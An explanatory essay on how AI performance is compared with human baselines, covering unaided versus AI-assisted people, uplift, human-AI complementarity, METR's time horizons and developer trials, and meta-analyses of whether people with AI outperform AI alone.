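# Comparing AI with unaided people or with people who use AI

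## What can AI be compared with when it is called superhuman?

Researchers usually call an AI system superhuman at a task when it does the task better than people do. The measured performance of those people is the human baseline, and it depends on which tools they are allowed to use. For example, chess programs play better than people who play without computers, and they rarely enter human tournaments now because they would win. But they do not appear to play better than people who use chess programs of their own.

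People who use AI compete with each other in correspondence chess, a slow form of the game in which opponents send each other their moves. After winning the 32nd world title, Edwards (2023) wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that the rules fully allow chess programs, called engines, and that strong events now regularly end without a single win. One of Edwards's wins in that final came from a clerical error. In the current world final, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, and Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, recorded every one of them as a draw. Both players in these games can use engines, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that an engine alone would also fail to beat such a player.

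The word "superhuman" does not specify what AI is being compared with. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims of superhuman performance on language tasks and found that many of the tests favoured the systems or made the comparison unfair. It concluded that there was no real evidence for or against superhuman performance. Researchers usually compare one AI with one person. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that machine-learning researchers consider a problem solved once the best system, working autonomously, passes a human baseline.

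### The baselines

An *unaided baseline* comes from people working without generative AI, though usually with the internet and ordinary software. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a recent example in which the company Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified accounting tasks without AI. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. OpenAI's unaided baseline for its GPT-5.4 model came from doctors who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

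An *assisted baseline* comes from people working with AI tools, and it means little unless the researchers name the tools. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can build AI agents for business work such as checking invoices or answering bank customers. The people in the comparison had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, running the model Opus 4.8. The AI builder did worse than the stronger human attempt on most tasks.

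A *fixed-date baseline* is the performance of people working with the tools that existed in a stated past year. For chess, that year could be 1996, when, as Edwards recalls, commercial engines were too weak to influence play meaningfully. Edwards recently ran his old correspondence games through modern engines, which found serious errors in almost every game. A modern engine is thus much stronger than a correspondence player of 1996 and, judging by the draws, about as strong as a correspondence player of 2026. Unlike the 1996 baseline, the assisted baseline rises whenever players get a better engine.

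Two more terms describe the other side of the comparison. *AI alone* means the system does the task without a person's contribution. A *human–AI team*, sometimes called a centaur, is a person and an AI system producing one answer together. When the person is working with the AI under test, the team's score and the assisted baseline are the same number.

### Four scores and the differences between them

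Suppose a test has 100 questions and a person working unaided gets 50 right. The AI alone gets 70. The same person gets 64 when working with that AI and 55 when working with a model from 2023. These figures are invented, but the same comparisons work for any test that reports these four kinds of score.

The AI leads the unaided person by 70 − 50 = 20 points. *Uplift*, which is how much better people do with an AI system than without it, is 64 − 50 = 14 points. The AI alone leads the person using it by 70 − 64 = 6 points. Uplift plus the AI's lead over assisted people always equals its lead over unaided people, here 14 + 6 = 20. If a report gives only the 20-point lead, readers can't tell how much of it is uplift.

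Now let the person and the AI work together better, so that the team scores 78, and leave everything else as it was.

| Difference, in points | Team scores 64 | Team scores 78 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone minus unaided person | 20 | 20 |
| AI alone minus person with the 2023 model | 15 | 15 |
| Uplift from the AI | 14 | 28 |
| AI alone minus person with the same AI | 6 | −8 |

The AI is still superhuman by the unaided and fixed-date baselines, and uplift has doubled and is still positive. But the AI no longer outperforms people who use it. Keeping the person involved now produces the most right answers, whereas before it lowered the score by 6 points. The team, which scores 78, shows *complementarity*, meaning that it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

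Researchers who study human-AI teams have other names for these differences. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, call the team's gain over the person alone "augmentation" and its gain over the better of the person and the AI working alone "synergy". On average, the experiments they pooled showed augmentation but no synergy, as in the 64 case. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds "impairment", where help from the AI makes people's decisions worse, and "automation", where the AI should replace the human decision, as it should in the 64 case if only scores matter.

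Real results can fall in the same order as the invented ones. On one set of 717 questions in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), unaided people were right 46.1% of the time, people helped by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 50.2%, and Sonnet alone 53.4%. Sonnet's 7.3-point lead over unaided people therefore consists of 4.1 points of uplift and 3.2 points that its users did not gain.

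A result like the 78 depends partly on the choice of task. *CentaurEval* (2025), a programming benchmark, uses problems intended to be unsolvable for current models alone and inefficient for unaided people, but manageable for the two together. The problems include tedious components such as boilerplate code, and the scoring is timed, so people have a reason to hand work to the AI. A team's win on such problems shows that complementarity is possible, but it is poor evidence of how common complementarity is in ordinary work, because the problems were selected for it.

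The idea that teams might lead for a time before machines overtake them is older than any of these tests. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider calculated that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". In the example, the interim lasts as long as the team outscores the AI, as it does with 78 against 70, and ends when the team falls behind. Licklider also compared a machine with unaided people, reporting that an IBM program proved theorems in plane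 geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors.

### The difference that each use requires

A capability milestone is a claim about what AI can do by itself, so it is measured as the score of the AI alone minus a human baseline. The size of the lead depends on the baseline. In the example, the AI leads unaided people by 20 points, people with 2023 tools by 15, and people with the same AI by 6. If people with the same AI score 78 instead, the AI alone trails them by 8.

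By contrast, a developer worried that a model could help someone make a weapon has to know the model's uplift, meaning what that person can do with the model that they could not do without it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests for misuse are essentially tests of a human–AI team, and argue that looking at the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

Testing AI alone can understate or overstate how much it helps people, so measuring uplift requires a test of people using it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data-science tasks that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT could not solve independently. Consultants with access to ChatGPT and training in its use still scored higher than the control group on three tasks, though lower than expert data scientists. A test of ChatGPT alone would have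 missed this gain. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median diagnostic score was 74% for doctors with conventional resources, 76% for doctors who also had GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4's own score was a poor guide to how much doctors would gain from using it.

Measuring uplift also requires choosing a starting point. If people could already use the 2023 model, the new one adds 64 − 55 = 9 points. Whether a developer counts 14 points or 9 depends on how its policy words the threshold.

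None of the four scores is enough to assess human oversight, because an overseer has to judge whether the system's work is right, which is a different task from answering the question. Suppose the person in the example sees each of the AI's 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and either keeps it or replaces it. One overseer might keep 62 of the right answers and correct 2 of the wrong ones. Another might keep only 49 of the right answers but correct 15 of the wrong ones. Both end with 64 right answers, but the first misses 28 of the AI's errors and the second misses 15. Where an error could do serious harm, the second is a much better overseer, despite replacing 21 right answers with wrong ones. A test of oversight therefore has to report separately how people do on the cases where the AI is wrong.

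*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reported results separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. One form of AI help improved people's accuracy when the AI was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. The participants were lay people recruited online, and the only AI was OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini, so experts might well do better. Still, an average over all the questions would have hidden the lack of benefit when the AI was wrong, and an overseer is there to catch those errors.

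### Which people, and under what conditions

Even after choosing a baseline, a researcher has several more choices to make about the human test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, lists many that developers should report: how many people took part, how long they had, what resources they could use and how they were paid. Developers should also disclose important differences between the human test and the AI's, such as whether people answered only the questions in their own field.

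Whether an AI counts as superhuman can depend on the expertise of the comparison group alone. The junior accountants in Barton's study averaged 37%, but individual results ranged from 0% to about 90%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 69% on the same tasks, far above the average accountant but well below the best. Opus 5 has since passed the best accountant's result. The benefit people get from using AI also varies with their expertise. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, support from a language model raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialist doctors. For expert specialists, the estimated gain was positive but not statistically significant, probably because they had less room to improve.

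A hacking competition in November 2025 showed a similar narrowing at the top, this time among teams rather than individuals. The organizer, Hack The Box, gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and teams with AI. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the human-only rate across the whole field, but at only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The only team to finish all 36 was human-only, while the best team with AI finished 32. The best teams with AI worked three to four times faster, however, so one of them might have won a shorter contest.

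When an AI works alone, its time and cost can also be compared with people's. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran autonomous agents on the 17 challenges of a 24-hour university contest in which students could work with an AI assistant. The best agent earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place behind one human team. It needed about a fifth of the running time and cost $96.32 in model fees. The comparison could look quite different in points per hour or per dollar, so anyone who claims that the agent is or is not superhuman should say which measure they mean.

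The remaining choice is which AI model assists the people. In *AppSci-Bench*, they worked with Opus 4.8, but the strongest model Srivastava and colleagues tested was Opus 5. Running by themselves in the same software, Opus 4.8 scored 39.9% on the benchmark and Opus 5 scored 55.7%. The same people might have set a higher baseline with Opus 5.

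## Do human baselines allow AI help, and can people still be tested without it?

Researchers have no common rule on whether people in baseline tests may use AI. Some ban it, some supply a specific model, and one widely cited measure of AI progress combines results from both kinds of test. Readers can't tell which tools people had unless the researchers report them, and many researchers document their baselines poorly.

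Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, checked 113 human baselines (115 in the later version, *Position*) against a framework built from research on measurement. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to show reliably how AI and people differ. Many studies tested too few people, and in others the people and the AI were in effect doing different tasks. This can easily happen when their tools differ, because if people may look things up and the model may not, their scores don't measure the same thing.

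To meet even the minimum requirement of the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers must disclose what resources people had, such as internet access or biological design tools. The requirement doesn't mention AI by name, but the standard's sample text describes experts with unrestricted internet access, "excluding AI assistance tools". Developers would do well to copy that phrase, because "internet access" alone now leaves open whether people could use a chatbot.

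STREAM favours human baselines partly because human performance is a more static point of comparison than the latest AI scores. An unaided baseline has this advantage, but an assisted one loses it if it is updated to use the latest models.

### Three designs

In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI held a contest at MIT to find a human baseline for FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 difficult mathematics questions. About forty strong undergraduates and subject experts worked in eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours to answer 23 questions. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. The teams averaged 19%, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%. Counting a question as solved if any team solved it raises the human score to 35%.

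The contest isolates the difference between an AI working alone and people with ordinary reference tools, but it did not produce a single baseline. The human score of 19% is probably too low because no team had an expert in all four advanced subjects, and the 35% is probably too high because it gives people eight attempts at each question and the model only one. Epoch AI reweighted the scores to match the difficulty of the full benchmark, which raised them to about 30% and 52%. But the same adjustment would have given o4-mini 37%, when its real score on the full benchmark was 19%.

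These results are dated, since today's models are far stronger than o4-mini. At the time, Epoch AI put the most informative human baseline at 30–50% and expected AI to pass it clearly by the end of 2025. o4-mini solved no question that every team had missed, so in an assisted baseline its answers could have helped individual teams but would have added nothing to the combined 35%.

In AppSci-Bench, people worked with Claude Code and Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues had two people attempt each of the seven tasks, under a soft limit of four hours, and nobody attempted a task they had written. The paper compares these attempts with the average of three successful attempts by Opus 4.8 alone.

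| Task | Two people, each with Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45 and 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for compliance | 0.43 and 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43 and 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 and 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from sales records | 0.51 and 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09 and 0.21 | 0.09 |

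The better of the two people beat the model on six tasks, but the other person beat it on only two. With so few participants, which person takes part matters about as much as whether one does at all. People were clearly better at finding out what the customer wanted. A simulated customer revealed the details of each task only when asked, and people drew out 83% of them, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the best model.

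Because both sides used the same model, the design comes close to isolating what a person adds to the model. But the people worked in Claude Code, while the model worked alone in software the researchers had written. When told to keep improving its work, Opus 5 scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in the researchers' software, so part of the human advantage could come from Claude Code. The study also can't show uplift, because nobody did the tasks without AI.

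In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) let human experts use AI to code and run experiments, but not to design them or interpret the results. The benchmark tests how well a person or model chooses experiments in AI research. The person or model describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI coder, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Nobody tells the coder whether it is working for a human or a model. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each of the eight tasks, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

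The score compares how much computing an expert and a model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor and the model needs 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 40 / 20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

Both sides have the same coder, so the comparison should mostly reflect judgement in choosing and interpreting experiments, not programming skill. On that narrower skill, Opus 5.5 is ahead of strong experts who think without AI. However, an expert at work could ask Opus 5.5 for ideas, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well the two would do together. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that the multiplier would change with a different coder or with baseline experts of different skill.

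In a harder version of four tasks, the models could not see how their work would be scored, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had attempted only the original version, with the scoring information, so Jaffe and Sherburn treat 0.54 as a lower bound on how the model would compare with experts under the same conditions.

### Rating tasks by how long people take

A human baseline can also be the time people take to complete a task. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It has become a common way to describe AI progress. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take to complete tasks at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

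To calculate it, Kwa and colleagues timed people on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and estimated the rest. Each task's rating, t, is usually the geometric mean of the successful human times. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted this curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, leading models' horizons doubled about every seven months.

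In the study by Kwa and colleagues, whether the human testers could use AI depended on the task. For 97 tasks that took between a minute and 30 hours, the researchers used attempts with screen and audio recordings, and discarded those with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Another 66 tasks took seconds, which left little time to consult an AI. But the testers did have AI tools for seven research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench.

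The researchers fixed the ratings of those seven tasks at eight hours, so AI help did not shorten them. The help probably raised the pass mark, which was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, and this makes the models look slightly worse. Because only seven of the 170 tasks are of this kind, the ratings are still close to an unaided baseline.

It would matter a great deal if testers used AI throughout. Suppose a task takes a skilled person eight hours unaided and two hours with AI. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks like this, its time horizon is eight hours by the unaided baseline and two hours by the assisted one, although its abilities are the same. Any milestone for artificial general intelligence (AGI) stated in hours of human work has the same ambiguity.

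If AI made people four times faster at every task, every model's horizon would be a quarter as long. If horizons double every seven months, models would need another 14 months to make up the difference, but the rate of growth would stay the same. AI is unlikely to speed up every task equally, though. Suppose it cuts the eight-hour task to two hours but a ten-minute task only to eight minutes. Models that progress from the short task to the long one would increase their horizon 48-fold based on unaided times but only 15-fold based on assisted times. If researchers timed people again every year with the newest AI, the times would keep falling, so models' horizons could stay flat even as their abilities improved.

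Who is tested can matter more than which tools they use. When Kwa and colleagues tried real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR (2026) estimates that using different conventions for human times, such as how to average them or treat failed attempts, could also change the horizon by more than a factor of 1.25.

The tasks are also becoming too short to measure the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing people on longer tasks would help, but each attempt would take days of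 skilled work, and the testers would have to do all of it without AI to keep the ratings comparable.

### The developers who would not work without AI

METR has also tried to measure uplift directly, by comparing the same developers with and without AI. Its first experiment ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers did not notice the slowdown, and on average they overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points.

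The second experiment began in August 2025, with newer AI tools. It included ten developers from the original study and 47 new ones, who together contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these estimates:

| Experiment | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

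A negative number means that tasks took less time with AI. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a speed-up, no effect or a small slowdown. METR does not trust the estimates, because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the study for that reason. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

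This makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the others from 20 hours to two. If the developer submits only the first five, the experiment will show no speed-up. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen what to submit. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up.

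Once the work began, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were mostly slow ones, leaving them out would make unaided work look faster than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running.

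The size of the bias is hard to estimate. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and an estimated 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the high end of those observed, which gave a speed-up of about 20%. This calculation favours large effects, but only those within the range of the data. The missing tasks may be unlike any observed, such as a task that AI cuts from 20 hours to two, a 90% reduction.

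METR proposed running shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, or giving everyone a fixed task so that nobody can hold back the tasks where AI helps most. It also suggested assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce task selection, but more developers might refuse to take part, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect. METR also proposed studying records of ordinary work, using better questionnaires and continuing to test AI agents by themselves, none of which requires anyone to give up AI.

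The questionnaire came first, between February and April 2026, when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. They reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI and a smaller increase in the value of their work, of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. A survey avoids having to recruit people to work unaided, but respondents have to imagine how they would have done without AI, and the developers in the first experiment did this badly. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

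METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) reported a pilot of a fixed-task experiment. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster, and the researchers randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

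Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, and nobody could choose an easier or harder task. But the pilot compares the gain from one model with the gain from another, not with working unaided. It also covers only one task, making a program run faster, which has a clearer measure of success than much research does.

### A hiring test that allowed AI

Employers who test job candidates must also decide whether to allow AI. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), the Anthropic engineer Tristan Hume explained that his team allowed it because candidates would have AI on the job. Since early 2024, more than 1,000 candidates had taken the team's take-home test, in which they made code run faster on a simulated computer chip.

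By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole test to Claude Code. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. Hume made the test harder and shortened it to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result, which came from someone who had used Claude 4 heavily. Opus 4.5 alone therefore did as well as the best of many people assisted by an older AI, but this doesn't show that it would match people who could use Opus 4.5 themselves. With unlimited time, the best human solution was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced by January 2026.

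Some colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume decided against it, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and because people still played a vital role in work done with AI, which a test should be able to show. Another option was to pass only candidates who did much better than Claude Code alone. But people typically spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. Hume worried that candidates who tried to direct Claude would always be behind it, and that their best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

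Hume designed a new test instead. Opus 4.5 solved his first attempt, based on a difficult problem from his own work. He kept a later version made of puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language, and early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work well. But the puzzles resemble the job less than the original test did. He also chose them because Claude did badly on them, so they can help rank candidates but are a poor guide to how people compare with AI in general.

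### Getting a baseline from people who use AI every day

Researchers can still get a baseline from people working without AI. Epoch AI got one by banning AI, and Jaffe and Sherburn got one with a partial ban. But it has become difficult to get a representative baseline, especially for long tasks in people's own jobs. The difficulty extends beyond software, since trials of AI in dangerous biology also need control groups without AI.

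**Blocking the network** is the most direct way to enforce a ban on AI, and it suits a supervised session of a few hours. But blocking the whole internet also removes manuals and search, so people would do worse than in an ordinary unaided baseline. Researchers could instead allow only approved sites or, as in the tests behind the time horizon, record people's screens. None of these measures would have solved METR's main problem, which was that developers were declining to take part or holding back tasks, not that they were secretly using AI.

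It may also be too late to recover the old baseline by banning AI. One developer in METR's study compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If people lose skills they no longer practise, those tested without AI in 2026 would score lower than those who took the same test in 2021, and AI's lead would look larger.

**Higher pay** should bring back some of the people who won't work without AI. METR cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50 between its two experiments and thinks this contributed to the selection, though it attributes most of it to developers' rising expectations of AI. The cost also grows as AI improves. At $50 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without costs $100 with AI and $1,000 without. METR expects that randomised trials might become increasingly expensive for this reason. Higher pay would probably work better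 with fixed tasks, because working slowly on those doesn't delay people's own projects.

A control group that uses **older models** is the easiest to recruit, as the November pilot suggests. The speed-ups from several such experiments could in principle be multiplied together. If people with an old model worked 1.2 times as fast as unaided people, and people with a new model worked 1.8 times as fast as those with the old one, the new model's speed-up over unaided work would be 1.2 × 1.8, or about 2.2. But the first experiment has to include unaided people, and the result is reliable only if the tasks and the kinds of people stay the same across experiments. The old model also has to remain available. Kwa and colleagues had to use substitutes for some early OpenAI models because the company no longer offered the originals. Using a model with downloadable weights avoids the risk of losing access.

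**Historical records** cost the least, and newer AI tools cannot contaminate them. Researchers can reuse the human times behind the time horizon for every new model. But records only exist for old tasks, and once solutions are public, models may learn them in training. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret to prevent this. Records of ordinary work also rarely show how long the same work would have taken under other conditions. When Epoch AI studied code engineers had written with AI, it had no measured times for unaided engineers, so it relied on rough estimates from AI judges. It treats the resulting time savings as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

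For most purposes, the best option is probably a fixed task with three randomly assigned groups: one without AI, one with an older downloadable model and one with the newest model. The unaided group could be small and well paid, and researchers would not need to recruit it again for every release. Instead, they could repeat the test with the older model. If people using it performed as before, the original unaided result would remain a reasonable starting point. If their performance differed, the people or their habits had changed, and the researchers would need a new unaided group.

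## Do people with AI outperform AI alone?

People with AI usually don't outperform AI alone when the AI is already better than the person. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. This is surprising because a person who can see the AI's answers could match its score by copying them all. If a team is less accurate than its AI, the person must have rejected right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

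### When overruling the AI pays off

Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases. A person working alone gets 65 right, including 10 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. If the person always knew whose answer to use, the team would get 80 + 10 = 90 right. But if the person corrects only 5 of the AI's errors and replaces 10 of its right answers with wrong ones, the team gets 80 + 5 − 10 = 75 right, 10 more than the person alone and 5 fewer than the AI alone.

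| What the person does | AI errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every answer | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrules the AI often, with poor judgement | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| Overrules it less, with better judgement | 5 | 2 | 83 |
| Always knows who is right | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Complementarity therefore requires two things. First, the person and the AI must make different errors. If the person also got wrong all 20 cases the AI got wrong, choosing between their answers could never produce more than 80 correct answers. Second, the person must be able to tell, often enough, which of them is right.

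How often is enough depends on how good the AI is. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The team's gain over the AI is

(1 − a) × c − a × s

which is positive only if c / s is greater than a / (1 − a). In the example, the person corrects 25% of the errors and spoils 12.5% of the right answers, a ratio of 2. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 4. At 95% it has to exceed 19, and at 99% it has to exceed 99. Someone who catches half of the AI's errors can afford to spoil up to 12.5% of the right answers from the 80% AI, but only about 0.5% of those from the 99% AI. So as AI improves, people have to become much more selective about overruling it, and the same arithmetic applies to anyone who checks an AI's work and can change it.

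Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions. They assumed that the final decision always keeps any answer the person and the AI agree on. Under this assumption, if the AI is more accurate than the person, the team beats both exactly when the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI. The researchers also examined data from seven clinical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's, and made a final decision.

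| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |

In the three studies where the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI, the team beat both. In the other four, the team did better than the doctors but worse than the AI. The X-ray result, which looks the most impressive, comes from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

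The knee study resembles the invented example. The AI was right in 1,242 of 1,548 readings. The doctors corrected 203 of its 306 errors but also turned 249 of its right answers into wrong ones. They would have scored 95% if they had always sided with whoever was right. In the colorectal study, doctors corrected only 42% of the AI's errors, compared with 66% in the knee study, but they still beat the AI because they turned only 5% of its right answers into wrong ones, compared with 20%. In five of the seven studies, including the knee study, the researchers simulated the AI's advice, so the AI's accuracy reflects their choices and not what a real product could do.

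When people with AI do worse than the AI alone, the shortfall shows misplaced reliance only if they saw the same answer that the AI gives when tested alone. A person who has to question a chatbot may never get that answer. The shortfall also measures only accuracy, and people may have other reasons to make a decision themselves, such as legal responsibility for it.

### The average over hundreds of experiments

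Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found the same pattern in a much larger set of studies. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

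Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly unfair to teams because, when people and AI are about equally good, the higher of their two measured averages will tend to be the one raised by chance. This may account for part of the shortfall.

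The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Teams beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments included an example of each, using the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI. People identifying birds from photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference must come from what people knew and how well they could judge its answers. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggested that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The experiments fit this explanation but did not test it directly.

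The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better party on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), but better on creation tasks, such as writing text or making images (+0.19). Only 34 results were for creation tasks, and their true average effect could easily be zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creation tasks may split more naturally into parts that need human insight and routine parts that AI can fill in. In the decision experiments, the person and the AI usually each did the whole task, and then the person made the final choice.

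Most of these experiments used older AI systems, which typically classified images or predicted outcomes. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, and almost none of the studies overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but scored 0.35 below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The confidence interval for that shortfall, −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps the earlier one, so the two analyses do not establish that the shortfall has grown, but they do suggest that it persists with generative AI.

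In the newer analysis, AI alone beat people by a wide margin on decision tasks but performed about as well as they did on creation tasks. This difference in the AI's strength relative to people may explain some of the apparent advantage of creation tasks.

There is much less evidence for the shortfall against AI alone than for the gain over unaided people. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, included AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also excludes work that hasn't been peer-reviewed, which tends to leave out tests of the newest models.

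Many teams can still succeed even when the average effect is below zero. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a 2026 study of end-of-life care, health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations written by doctors, by AI, or by AI and then revised by doctors. An estimated 85% of the revised drafts scored at least 4, compared with 65% of the doctors' own explanations and 53% of the AI's. Revising a draft is a creation task, and the doctors seem to have been at least as good as the AI on their own, so both favourable conditions from the 2024 analysis were present.

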